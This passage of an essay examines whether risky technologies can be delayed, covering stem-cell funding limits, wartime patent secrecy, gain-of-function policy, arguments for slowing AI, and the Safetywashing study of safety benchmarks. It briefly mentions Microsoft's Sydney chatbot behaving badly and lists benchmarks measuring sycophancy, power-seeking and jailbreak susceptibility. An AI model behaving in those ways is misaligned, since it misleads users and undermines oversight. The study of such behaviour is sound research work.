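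Sandberg chose well-known cases to illustrate patterns and did not draw a sample, so this list can't be used to estimate a success rate. Still, he predicts from it that somebody will sooner or later develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, whatever the law says. The benchtop DNA printer is an intermediate case. A ban would be very hard to enforce once thousands of laboratories own one, but while only a few companies make them, a government could still require every machine to check what its owner prints.

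### American limits on stem-cell money

Catalogues of this kind record whether a restriction held, but seldom how much delay it caused. Economists have measured how much restrictions affected American research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body.

In August 2001 the Bush administration allowed the first federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, but only on cell lines that already existed. Many scientists still saw the policy as a restriction, because the Clinton administration had led them to expect more and they thought newer cell lines were more promising.

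*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 founding articles in stem-cell research, separately for American and foreign authors. It did the same for 51 articles on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998 and both were fashionable, but the policy affected only stem-cell research. A drop in the American share of both fields would probably have had a general cause, such as the growth of science in other countries, whereas a drop only in stem-cell research would suggest that the policy was responsible.

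In 2001, American follow-up work was about 51% below the level predicted from foreign output and the comparison field. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. Output at the leading American universities recovered almost completely, and papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined less than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude from this, and from conversations with scientists, that well-connected researchers found other money or worked with people in countries with looser rules. A few states also began to fund the research, but little of that money had arrived when the recovery started.

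By a rough calculation from these percentages, American scientists would have lost nearly three years' worth of output from 2001 to 2007 if expected output had been the same every year. They and foreign scientists had produced similar amounts of follow-up work before the policy, so the world would have lost a little under a year and a half of work if other countries neither filled the gap nor slowed down too. Furman and colleagues found no clear rise or fall in stem-cell output after separating out the extra American effect, so other countries do not seem to have filled the gap, although this kind of test could easily miss a modest response.

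This is a substantial delay for a policy that banned nothing. But the method counts only papers that cite a particular set of older papers, so it would miss scientists who took an entirely new direction, and a delay in these papers doesn't necessarily mean a delay in medical treatments. The policy's supporters objected to destroying embryos and were not trying to prevent a catastrophe, so nobody was hurrying to finish a protective technology during the delay.

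Furman and colleagues chose a field where they expected scientists to resist the policy, because the research was exciting, other funders were available, and most researchers disagreed with the reasons for the policy. The same policy might work better where scientists share the concerns behind it, or where nobody else wants to fund the research.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

American wartime secrecy lasted about as long as von Neumann said secrecy could, but mainly because the government chose to end it. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 those who talked risked up to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the more than 11,000 orders that followed, on subjects from radar and cryptography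 to synthetic rubber. They affected about one in 25 patents filed. Officials lifted some early, but most ended together on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

Comparing secret inventions directly with open ones would mislead, because officials chose the important ones to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. Because secrecy ended at the same time for all of them, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross therefore looked at how the difference between secret and open patents changed with the year of filing.

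For applications from 1940 and 1941, secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent, roughly doubling it. Secrecy also held back other inventors. Among patents from outside the government's wartime research programme, secret ones from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than secret ones from 1940, after adjusting for the difference between open patents from those two years. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions made within the next few years, and the difference then faded. Gross calls this a “lost generation” of follow-on invention. Secrecy delayed later work but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

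He found a similar delay in products for sale, judging by the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared there in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

To see whether the secrets had leaked, Gross traced 1,143 words that first entered patent titles during the war. Words from secret patents did not become relatively more common in the text of other patents, or in the books Google has scanned, until 1945. This is decent evidence that the public did not learn of the inventions early. It is weaker evidence that enemies did not, since a spy has no reason to publish. The armed forces' other security rules may also have helped keep the inventions secret.

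Gross treats the lost inventions as a drawback of secrecy, but someone who wanted to slow a risky technology would see them as the purpose. A few years of secrecy produced a few years of delay. However, Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on work among firms with contracts in the government's research programme, which could ask for permission to share what they knew. Secrecy held back outsiders, while the people working on weapons could carry on. It can keep a dangerous design from terrorists, but it does little to slow a government or company that already has the design.

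The effects could also outlast the orders. Firms that had received many orders, especially small firms without a government customer, were still less likely to patent in the affected fields in the late 1950s. They may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, though Gross thinks this less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Secrecy can also last longer than von Neumann's half a decade, as two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. The American government still issues such orders, but between 2005 and 2015 it did so for only about one in 5,000 applications.

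### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments are closer to what Bostrom had in mind than stem cells or synthetic rubber. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld funding from some experiments that might make certain respiratory viruses more dangerous, and then resumed it with a new review process. Such a pause is useful if people spend the time developing better vaccines or making laboratories safer, but it does not ensure that they will.

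A later oversight policy, written in 2024, never got started. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May the White House issued an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Earlier announcements listed in the National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) show that the agency began to terminate or suspend projects within weeks of the order.

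The White House missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Critics of the research feared that no meaningful restriction would come at all. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), appeared in July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. Agencies then had another 180 days to write their own guidance. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) notes that the projects NIH paused in June 2025 remain suspended in the meantime. The government's delays have therefore prolonged the slowdown well beyond the original timetable.

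The new policy is meant to separate dangerous research from harmless research. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results. These include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Research that might conceivably have such a result can go ahead if an independent board agrees it falls outside the definition. The U.S. government says the policy does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures, and the policy allows faster reviews in an emergency.

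How well the separation works will depend on borderline cases. Suppose a team wants to know whether a vaccine will still protect people after the virus mutates, and the obvious experiment is to produce the mutations. The team would have to assess the risks with its institution's committee and then wait for the national board's review, which should take up to 90 days where practicable. A few months' delay to a vaccine is worth accepting if the policy delays a dangerous virus by years. But scientists who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result can lose their eligibility for federal grants for up to five years, and some may decide to study something safer, which would set the protective work back by more than 90 days.

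The restriction also has gaps, because it withholds money but does not ban the research. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new law. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent procedures, though ignoring this may cost them grants later. Scientists may still design dangerous agents on a computer, unless a foreign organisation on the government's list of concern is involved, and other countries can set their own rules.

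Under Sandberg's conditions, the restriction's clear strength is that the US government funds much of this research, which gives it something close to a single point of enforcement. Its clear weakness is that a virus laboratory is far smaller and easier to hide than a uranium plant. Demand is harder to judge. Private donors and state governments funded stem-cell research because they hoped for cures, and few of them have an equally strong reason to fund work on a more transmissible influenza virus. Replacement funding will therefore probably be scarcer this time, and the delay longer.

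### Katja Grace on slowing AI

On this evidence, premise 3 is roughly right about stopping a technology for good but too pessimistic about delaying one. A funding limit reduced the output of American stem-cell science for years, and secrecy held back a generation of inventions. But in both cases governments restricted their own scientists and firms. Many people who worry about AI have assumed that nothing comparable is possible with AI.

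Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in 2022 that people who feared AI might kill everyone had hardly examined whether its development could be slowed. They were willing to spend decades trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others to build dangerous systems more slowly. Grace objected that they worked harder when safety research proved difficult while treating difficulty in slowing AI as a reason to stop discussing it. She had no firm view on whether any particular slowdown was a good idea, but thought the first guess should be that it probably was.

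She also doubted that economic forces are as strong as people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If a drug that valuable went undeveloped for eleven years without anyone trying to delay it, modest obstacles might slow other technologies a good deal. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because companies can already see the profits and are competing for them.

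The usual objection to slowing down is that a cautious country or company would only hand the lead to a reckless one. Grace answers with a simple game between two players. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, so building is the better choice whatever the other side does. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose their ten units. With her payoffs, each player should build regardless of what the other does if that chance is below 45%. Above 90%, neither should build even if the other does. In between, each should do what the other does, so they can avoid a race if they trust each other to hold back.

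Grace made up the payoffs to show that not every competition is an arms race, so they are not evidence of which game real developers are in. The players also have to agree about the danger. If one side believes the chance of disaster is 60% and the other believes it is 10%, the second will build anyway, and the first then does better by building too. Slowing AI may therefore depend less on treaties than on whether developers come to agree on the risk. Grace thought that good information, social pressure and similar rules in different countries could all move people in the same direction without a central agreement.

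Critics of her argument also objected that progress may speed up after a pause and make up the lost time. Suppose AI normally advances one step a year, and developers stop building larger systems for two years while computer chips and programming methods keep improving. When they start again, they may take three steps in a year. AI is then as advanced as it would have been without the pause, but people have had one year to adjust to changes that would otherwise have been spread over three. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on what people could do during it. It helps more if safety researchers can prepare in advance than if they can learn only by studying the newest systems, because a pause gives them no new systems to study.

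Another objection is that pressure to slow down falls mainly on developers who already care about safety. Campaigners may win rules that bind companies with large safety teams but not companies that dismiss the concern. This is the same as the drug researchers' problem, and it is a good reason to prefer restrictions that do not depend on the developer's goodwill.

Computer chips may offer a single point at which governments can enforce limits on AI, which few technologies have. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML, the maker of chip-printing machines, to restrict its sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. But Nielsen observes that a few years after an enormous team builds a leading AI system, a tiny team with few resources can often do better. A limit on large computing projects might therefore delay any given AI ability by only a few years, unless governments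 kept tightening the limit.

### One developer's pause

A developer can pause its own work immediately, without a law or treaty, but acting alone it can delay a technology only by about as much as its lead over its closest rival. Suppose the leading developer of some AI system is four months ahead. A three-month pause would delay the system by three months, but a year-long pause would delay it by only four, because the rival would finish first. The delay might be a little longer if the rival had been copying the leader's work.

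It also matters what the developer stops. A company that finishes a system but postpones its release keeps the public from using it, which may prevent a good deal of harm. But the company's own staff can still use the system, perhaps to build the next one, and a thief can still steal it. In Bostrom's terms, the company has delayed implementation but not development. Stopping the training of a new system comes closer to delaying development, although engineers may use the time to improve their methods and later make up some of the delay.

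Even a pause of a few weeks proves that the company was able to halt the work and that its managers were willing to bear the cost, which some people would have doubted beforehand. It is poor evidence that the same managers would stop for two years while a competitor carried on, because a longer pause costs more and a short one may not lose the company a single customer.

The recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s came much closer to stopping a whole field, because nearly everyone who could do the experiments belonged to one small community that relied on public grants. To slow AI in the same way, the leading companies, including those in rival countries, would have to stop together and have some way of checking on each other. As costs fell, the agreement would have to cover smaller developers too. The participants would also have to agree in advance on what would end the pause. A fixed date might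 arrive with the protective work half finished, and waiting for a particular safety test would require someone to be developing that test.

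## Whether anything remains beyond funding protective technology

People rarely manage to delay a risky technology by more than a few years, so anyone who follows the principle will probably spend most of their effort on developing protective technology sooner. Premise 4 of the emptiness charge is that nobody needs a principle to know they should do that.

### What defenders concede

Several defenders have moved some way towards the critics. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that preventing a risky technology may prove too hard, but that people might still reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by “speeding up the development of protective technologies relative to dangerous ones”. Bostrom had told people both to slow dangerous technologies and to speed up beneficial ones, and in this passage Ord relies on the second. The condition “relative to dangerous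 ones” still excludes some projects that speed up protective technology. A grant that brought a vaccine and a weapon forward by the same two years would not qualify, even though it might satisfy a funder whose only aim was to support vaccines.

Sandberg prefers what he calls “positive” approaches, partly because he doubts that bans can hold. He also considers them politically easier, because scientists usually resist threats to their funding but are excited by new money for desirable technology, which they are free to choose how to use. However, he expects the approach to fail where people believe that one side's gain must be another's loss, as laboratories would if the new money came out of their own grants.

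The main academic defence, by Sandbrink and colleagues, became more modest with each version. The October 2022 title called differential technology development a “responsible innovation principle”. The version last revised in December 2023 called it an “innovation governance consideration”, and the abstract now described it as one lens among others. The 2024 journal version dropped the term “differential technology development” from its title and abstract but kept a close variant as a keyword.

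They claimed less authority for the idea but still suggested slowing risk-increasing technologies. The 2022 abstract suggests that it may be beneficial to “delay” them, and the two later abstracts suggest that people might “delay or halt” them. Authors rename papers for many reasons, including reviewers' requests, so the new titles are only weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

Jason Crawford recommends much the same practice as Ord for a different reason. Responding to a quotation of Ord's sentence in an online question session, he said that the difficulty of preventing risky technologies was the wrong reason to concentrate on safety. He argued that most of them are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely rather than prevent them. In his view, technology makes people safer when they deliberately aim at safety, but tends to create risks as a side effect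 when they aim at anything else, such as speed or abundance. He thought differential technological development was much better than slowing all progress for safety's sake, which he considers a fundamental error.

Ord and Crawford could fund the same projects for years but disagree once slowing a technology became easy. If a government could reliably delay the benchtop DNA printer by five years, the obstacle Ord mentions would be gone, but Crawford would still object that biologists were losing five years of a useful machine. So for someone who reasons as Ord does in that sentence, the principle reduces to funding protection only because restrictions work badly, and new evidence about them could change the advice.

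### As obvious as utilitarianism

After reading Bostrom's 2002 statement of the principle, Pattern, a forum commenter, called it "an idea that seems as good and obvious as utilitarianism". The writer who had quoted Bostrom agreed in a sense, but warned that an idea can seem obvious only after somebody has said it. The writer thought that most funders, universities, scientists and politicians who make decisions about technology do not think in terms of the principle. In the debate about gain-of-function research, for example, people mostly argue about whether an experiment does slightly more good than harm. They seldom ask whether they could direct more money to reducing the danger.

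The writer gave no figures on how decision-makers reason, so the general claim rests on one example, though a good one. A foundation that asks only whether an influenza experiment is worth its risks might decide that it just about is, and fund it without comparing it with something better. For the same field, Sandberg suggests funding vaccines that work against the whole class of viruses under study, or building weak points into the viruses that scientists work with. Neither idea is likely to come up in an argument about whether to permit a particular experiment.

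The same writer cited a remark by Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked why people who cannot tell whether a project is good or bad for the world don't find one they are confident is good. He then objected to his own advice, since a project with a 55% chance of being good might be valuable enough to justify the gamble.

Pattern also raised the harder problem that a protective technology sometimes depends on the risky one, which must then be invented first. In such cases, slowing down looks sensible before the risky technology arrives but harmful afterwards. If scientists can make a vaccine only by working with a new kind of virus, delaying the virus delays the vaccine too. Once the virus exists, any restriction that slows the vaccine leaves people unprotected for longer. Besides favoring protective technology, a funder in this position needs to know which inventions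 depend on which others.

### Two rules for the same budget

A funder who can afford only one project could choose it by either of two rules. The first is to fund the project that brings protection forward the most. The second is to fund the project that improves the lead time the most, which means subtracting any time by which the project also brings the danger forward. If both rules always led to the same choice, premise 4 would be correct.

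In the earlier example, small groups will be able to build a pandemic virus in 2040, and the vaccine will come in 2045. Grant A pays a laboratory to alter dangerous viruses and test vaccines against them. It brings the vaccine forward by 12 months, but other people can learn from the laboratory's published methods, which brings the danger forward by 3 months. Grant B pays for quicker clinical trials. It brings the vaccine forward by 10 months and doesn't affect the danger. Under the first rule, A is better because it brings the vaccine forward by more. Under the second, B is better because it shortens the gap between the danger and the vaccine by 10 months, while A shortens it by 9.

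With a 1% chance of a release in each unprotected year, the original five-year gap carries a risk of about 4.90%. Grant A cuts this to 4.18% and grant B to 4.10%. The rules favor different grants, but the resulting risks differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Grant A also delivers the vaccine two months earlier than B, so a funder who expects it to prevent a lot of ordinary illness could reasonably choose A. But if A brought the danger forward by 9 months, it would cut the risk only to 4.66%, and a funder following the first rule would choose the much less protective grant.

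Both rules require the funder to estimate how much sooner the vaccine will come, and the second also requires an estimate of how much sooner the danger will come. In the original example, the second rule would rank A first if the side effect were one month instead of three, and nobody can forecast the consequences of virus research to within two months. The second rule is therefore practical only when the projects differ by a wide margin. When neither project affects the danger, as with two designs for a sewage sensor, the two rules give the same ranking and premise 4 is right.

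A critic might object, I think correctly, that no careful funder uses the first rule, because "protects most" ought to mean "lowers total risk most", and an earlier danger is part of the total. Defenders therefore can't claim that the principle gives a new goal to someone who already wants to minimise total risk. It does give that person something to check, namely how much each project would hasten or delay the danger. A foundation that funds pandemic prevention can easily forget to check this, because every proposal it receives is about protecting people.

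### Protection that already comes first

Now suppose the vaccine will come in 2035, five years before the danger. A grant that brings it forward to 2034 may still save people from ordinary disease, but it adds no protection against a virus that nobody can build until 2040. The second rule needs a correction, because the lead time still increases from five years to six. The funder should count only the time people would spend unprotected from the virus, which is already zero.

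Nobody knows such dates exactly, so some extra speed can be worth funding in case the vaccine would otherwise come too late. If the funder's best guess is that the vaccine will arrive five years before it is needed, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of five years, there is a 16% chance that it will come too late, and the expected unprotected time is about five months. A grant that brings the vaccine forward by a year cuts this by about 1.6 months. If the best guess were 15 years before it is needed, the same grant would cut the expected unprotected time by less than a day. If the vaccine were certain to be several years late, the grant would cut it by the full year.

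A funder who considers only how much sooner a grant brings protection would value all three grants equally. A funder who estimates the unprotected time would pay a lot for the third grant and little or nothing for the second, and could then spend the money saved on protection against another danger.

Protection may often have such a head start. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the 2023 version of Clancy's paper, argues that new technologies are expensive at first and become cheaper as people refine them. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in every thousand American workers and used about 1/500 of the country's GDP. Governments and other large groups can therefore afford a new technology long before small groups can, and they can use the interval to build defences. The paper concludes that permanently faster science makes people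 safer, presumably because defenders then have more new discoveries to use during that interval.

But a government that could afford sewage sensors in every large city by 2030 may buy them only after an outbreak. Sandberg describes a similar delay with permissive action links, devices introduced in the 1960s to reduce the risk of someone misusing a nuclear weapon. Many in the armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg adds that safety technologies are often useless when added late, which is why security engineers prefer to build them in from the start. The lead time should therefore run from the date when the protection is working.

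### Useful projects that make the danger come sooner

The two rules differ most over projects that nobody regards as protective. Suppose a benchtop DNA printer would bring the danger forward by six months but also help biologists find treatments that save 200,000 lives. The first rule does not apply, because the printer protects nobody from the virus. A foundation that uses this rule for its pandemic budget would leave the printer to the colleagues who fund general biology, and they might count only the treatments. If they funded it on that basis, both teams would have followed their instructions, but the foundation would have brought the danger forward without anyone deciding to.

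Under the second rule, the foundation has to count the six months, which add about half a percentage point to the chance of a release before the vaccine arrives. If a release would kill 20 million people, that means roughly 100,000 expected deaths, fewer than the printer prevents. A sufficiently deadly pandemic would reverse the comparison. The foundation could also fund both the printer and a project that brings the vaccine forward by six months, so that people are unprotected for no longer than before. It could not work out how large that second project needs to be from a general preference for protective technology.

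The foundation should count only the part of the six months that its own money causes. *Differential technological development* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom describes how people can misuse this point. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone. Even a mostly altruistic person might develop it, reasoning that somebody else will cause the harm anyway, so their own country may as well have the benefit. This reasoning is sound for one funder with no leverage, but if several funders reason this way, each may be the "somebody else" the others have in mind.

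In these examples a funder can buy enough protection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on such protection if governments regulate AI lightly and powerful systems spread to many people, including terrorists. Defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. If there were five kinds of weapon and an independent 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of adequate defences against all five would be only 59%.

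If a weapon has no adequate defence, a funder who follows the first rule may keep spending on research that cannot succeed. Only delaying the weapon helps, and that may not work for long. The principle might well fail then, but not because its advice is obvious.

### Three reasons to want a technology later

Premise 4 also treats slowing down as a single thing that people either can or cannot do. The forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three reasons for wanting a major advance to come in 50 years instead of 5. A commenter gave a biotechnology example of each.

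If the reason for delay is ordering, people want a risky technology to come after a specific development that makes it safer. The commenter would like cheap benchtop DNA printers to come after good methods of screening what customers print. The number of years does not matter in itself, so delaying printers from 5 to 50 years away achieves nothing if screening is no more likely to come first. Someone with this aim should forecast which will come first, speed up screening, and look for ways to slow printer development if screening falls behind.

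Gradualness means advancing in small steps. The commenter's example is the release of gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. If scientists start small, they can watch for side effects before going further. Small steps also give more people a chance to notice a coming danger, and give those already working on it a clearer idea of what they have to prevent. Useful actions here include making sure outsiders learn of each advance and persuading developers to slow down after a breakthrough.

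Delaying a technology is useful when nobody can name the particular invention to wait for. The commenter mentions editing genes that future children would inherit. Scientists such as Jennifer Doudna have called for a broad public conversation about this, and more time to develop norms, before anyone uses it. A delay gives people time for all kinds of preparation, including laws, institutions and technology. It is less targeted than planning the order in which technologies are developed, but it depends less on the planners having thought of the right invention. To judge whether a delay is worthwhile, someone has to estimate how much useful preparation people would do in each extra year.

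These aims can conflict. A pause in AI development puts powerful AI further away, but developers may then make up the lost time in one large jump. Whether someone supports a pause may therefore depend on whether they care more about distance or gradualness. Speeding up the first steps of a technology could help people see the danger earlier, but according to the post, this will seldom make sense because the later steps usually speed up too.

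A regulator can also make a technology expand gradually, instead of banning it or only funding protection against it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who lets a firm expand a technology but limits how much it can add in each period. At first nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad, and the firm can never undo an expansion. Using the technology on a larger scale reveals some of its effects, but risks locking in a dangerous technology. Other effects appear only with time, and waiting for them postpones the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society does if the technology is good, or lose less if it is bad.

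Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit that changes as new information comes in. The guarantee holds however the firm learns and for a wide range of motives. Roughly, the limit stops a firm from going faster than the regulator thinks wise. A firm that goes slower has usually learned something worrying or is waiting to learn more, which leaves society no worse off. If the technology has only a finite number of levels, such a limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

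The result still holds when the regulator also wants more time for safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent this by letting a bad technology become good over time, but more slowly if it is already in large-scale use. Their theorem gives the form of the policy but not a safe speed, which the regulator has to work out from its own beliefs about the danger. The model also has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it by ignoring the limit.

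The value of delay also depends on whether people delay one technology or several. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the principle as a policy that might delay all risky technologies together, including advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, while investing in safety research. People could then postpone superintelligence without having to face advanced nanotechnology before they had a superintelligence to help. The paper acknowledges that the necessary coordination may be hard. It suggests that delaying AI by one year might be worthwhile even if people could delay nothing else, because AI is probably the most dangerous of these technologies to introduce. A delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably would not be worthwhile, because the other technologies would arrive in the meantime.

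### A tie-breaker, a weight or a veto

A funder who knew exactly how much each project would change the lead time would still have to decide how much ordinary benefit to give up for a better lead time. In 2021 Peter Hartree could not think of any public discussion of this question, and three years later Nielsen left it open. Nielsen wants liberal societies to prioritise differential technological development “strongly”, but acknowledges that this does not specify how strongly. He also considered “absolutely”, which he thinks should in principle leave room for a lot of experimentation. But he suspects that in practice a society would gradually come to put safety before everything else, to its own long-run detriment.

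At its weakest, the principle could be a tie-breaker that a funder uses only when two projects are otherwise equally good. Exact ties are rare, but if a funder's estimates of ordinary benefit could easily be wrong by a factor of two, it can't tell which of many proposals is better, so a tie-breaker would still affect many grants. It would never stop the foundation from funding the DNA printer over a clearly less useful project.

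As a veto, the principle would forbid any project that shortens the lead time. The foundation would have to reject the printer even if it saved ten million lives. It would also have to reject a great deal of basic biology, because much of it probably makes some danger arrive at least a few hours sooner. A veto is easier to defend for a narrow class of work with little ordinary benefit, such as developing biological weapons. Bostrom's original 2002 paper already varied the strength of its advice with the technology. It comes close to a veto on biological weapons, recommending that they be delayed “as much as possible”, but it calls developments that help attack and defence equally “neutral” from a security point of view and allows their other benefits to count in their favour.

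The remaining option is to weigh a change in the lead time against the other harms and benefits. Paul Christiano, whom *Differential technological development* quotes, gives a reason to weigh it heavily. He thinks material progress must eventually reach a limit, so faster progress mainly makes the same things happen sooner. If the world of 1900 had arrived in 1800, people would have enjoyed the nineteenth century much more, but the distant future would have been about the same. A catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects would change all of that future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has less reason to weigh the lead time so heavily, because those people would benefit greatly from faster progress.

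In the printer example, each extra unprotected month carries about a 0.083% chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, so avoiding one such month saves roughly 17,000 lives in expectation. If the chance of a release were 0.01% a year instead of 1%, it would save about 170. Disagreements of that size are realistic, since the experts and superforecasters in Clancy's model differed by a factor of more than 140 about the risk of extinction. A foundation that uses the principle as a weight has to choose an estimate like these and defend it to colleagues whose own estimates may be a hundred times smaller.

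## What researchers and laboratories can do with the principle

Scientists and companies make choices about their own work, while a foundation that weighs lead time against lives saved is choosing among other people's projects. Scientists and companies choose which projects to pursue, sometimes decide not to develop a possible invention, and decide who gets to use their inventions first.

### A safety method that helped sell chatbots

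Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate or compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one rates highly. Christiano saw it as the simplest plausible way to get an AI system to do what people want, and as a step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. In late 2022, nearly two years after he left, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023.

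By early 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano had developed for the sake of safety, seemed to have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers have to solve the basic problems first, because few people will take a speculative flaw in RLHF seriously if nobody has tried it, and that more ambitious methods need the same machinery. He thought the commercial effect was small, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and others would soon have developed RLHF. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI and then catch up in a rush. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

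Oliver Habryka, replying under the post, found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed the success more to the free, convenient chat page and to people realizing late how good such models already were.

OpenAI had trained one version of its model on answers that reviewers rated highly, and the next version with full RLHF. Christiano said the second was only modestly better, though OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that he called it “economically unviable”. He took it as a sign of what a company gets without RLHF, but he relied on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

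Habryka and Christiano's disagreement shrank once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion of that, or 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that this increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the added money would speed up AI three to five times as much as average AI spending, which would make the estimate three to ten weeks.

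Another commenter argued that Christiano's work did no good if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that he was responsible for the harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but it also limits how far replaceability can excuse a harmful project. If others were about to do the same work, both the harm and the benefit shrink, but a project that was harmful on balance stays harmful.

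Christiano estimated the harm in days but did not quantify the benefit he described. If RLHF brought AI forward by two weeks, bringing solutions to harder safety problems forward by two months would have improved the lead time, while bringing them forward by only one week would have made it worse. Nobody can date the solution to a problem that is still unsolved, so even an insider could not establish in hindsight whether the project had helped.

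The principle gives better advice about what to work on next. Christiano's list of promising work included failures that are rare but very costly, tasks whose results people cannot easily check, and cases where a model seems to know something it does not tell its users. A company has a strong reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers and a weaker one to fix failures that customers never notice. A researcher who works on these unnoticed failures is less likely to speed up sales and is harder to replace.

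### Testing whether a safety test measures safety

It is easy to claim that a project belongs to the second kind. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to check such claims. The title refers to presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety. If larger models automatically do better on a safety benchmark (a standard test of some safety property), a high score may show only that the model is larger.

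They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. For example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion scored −7.56.

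Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and measured the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, 0% if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to look less safe. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

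| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used to study how people could supervise AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
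| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts at trickery | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks examined were highly correlated with capability. That half included the two tests of whether a model gives answers people prefer, which is what RLHF trains it to do. The result fits Habryka's worry better than Christiano's hopes, but it concerns the benchmarks, not everything RLHF achieves.

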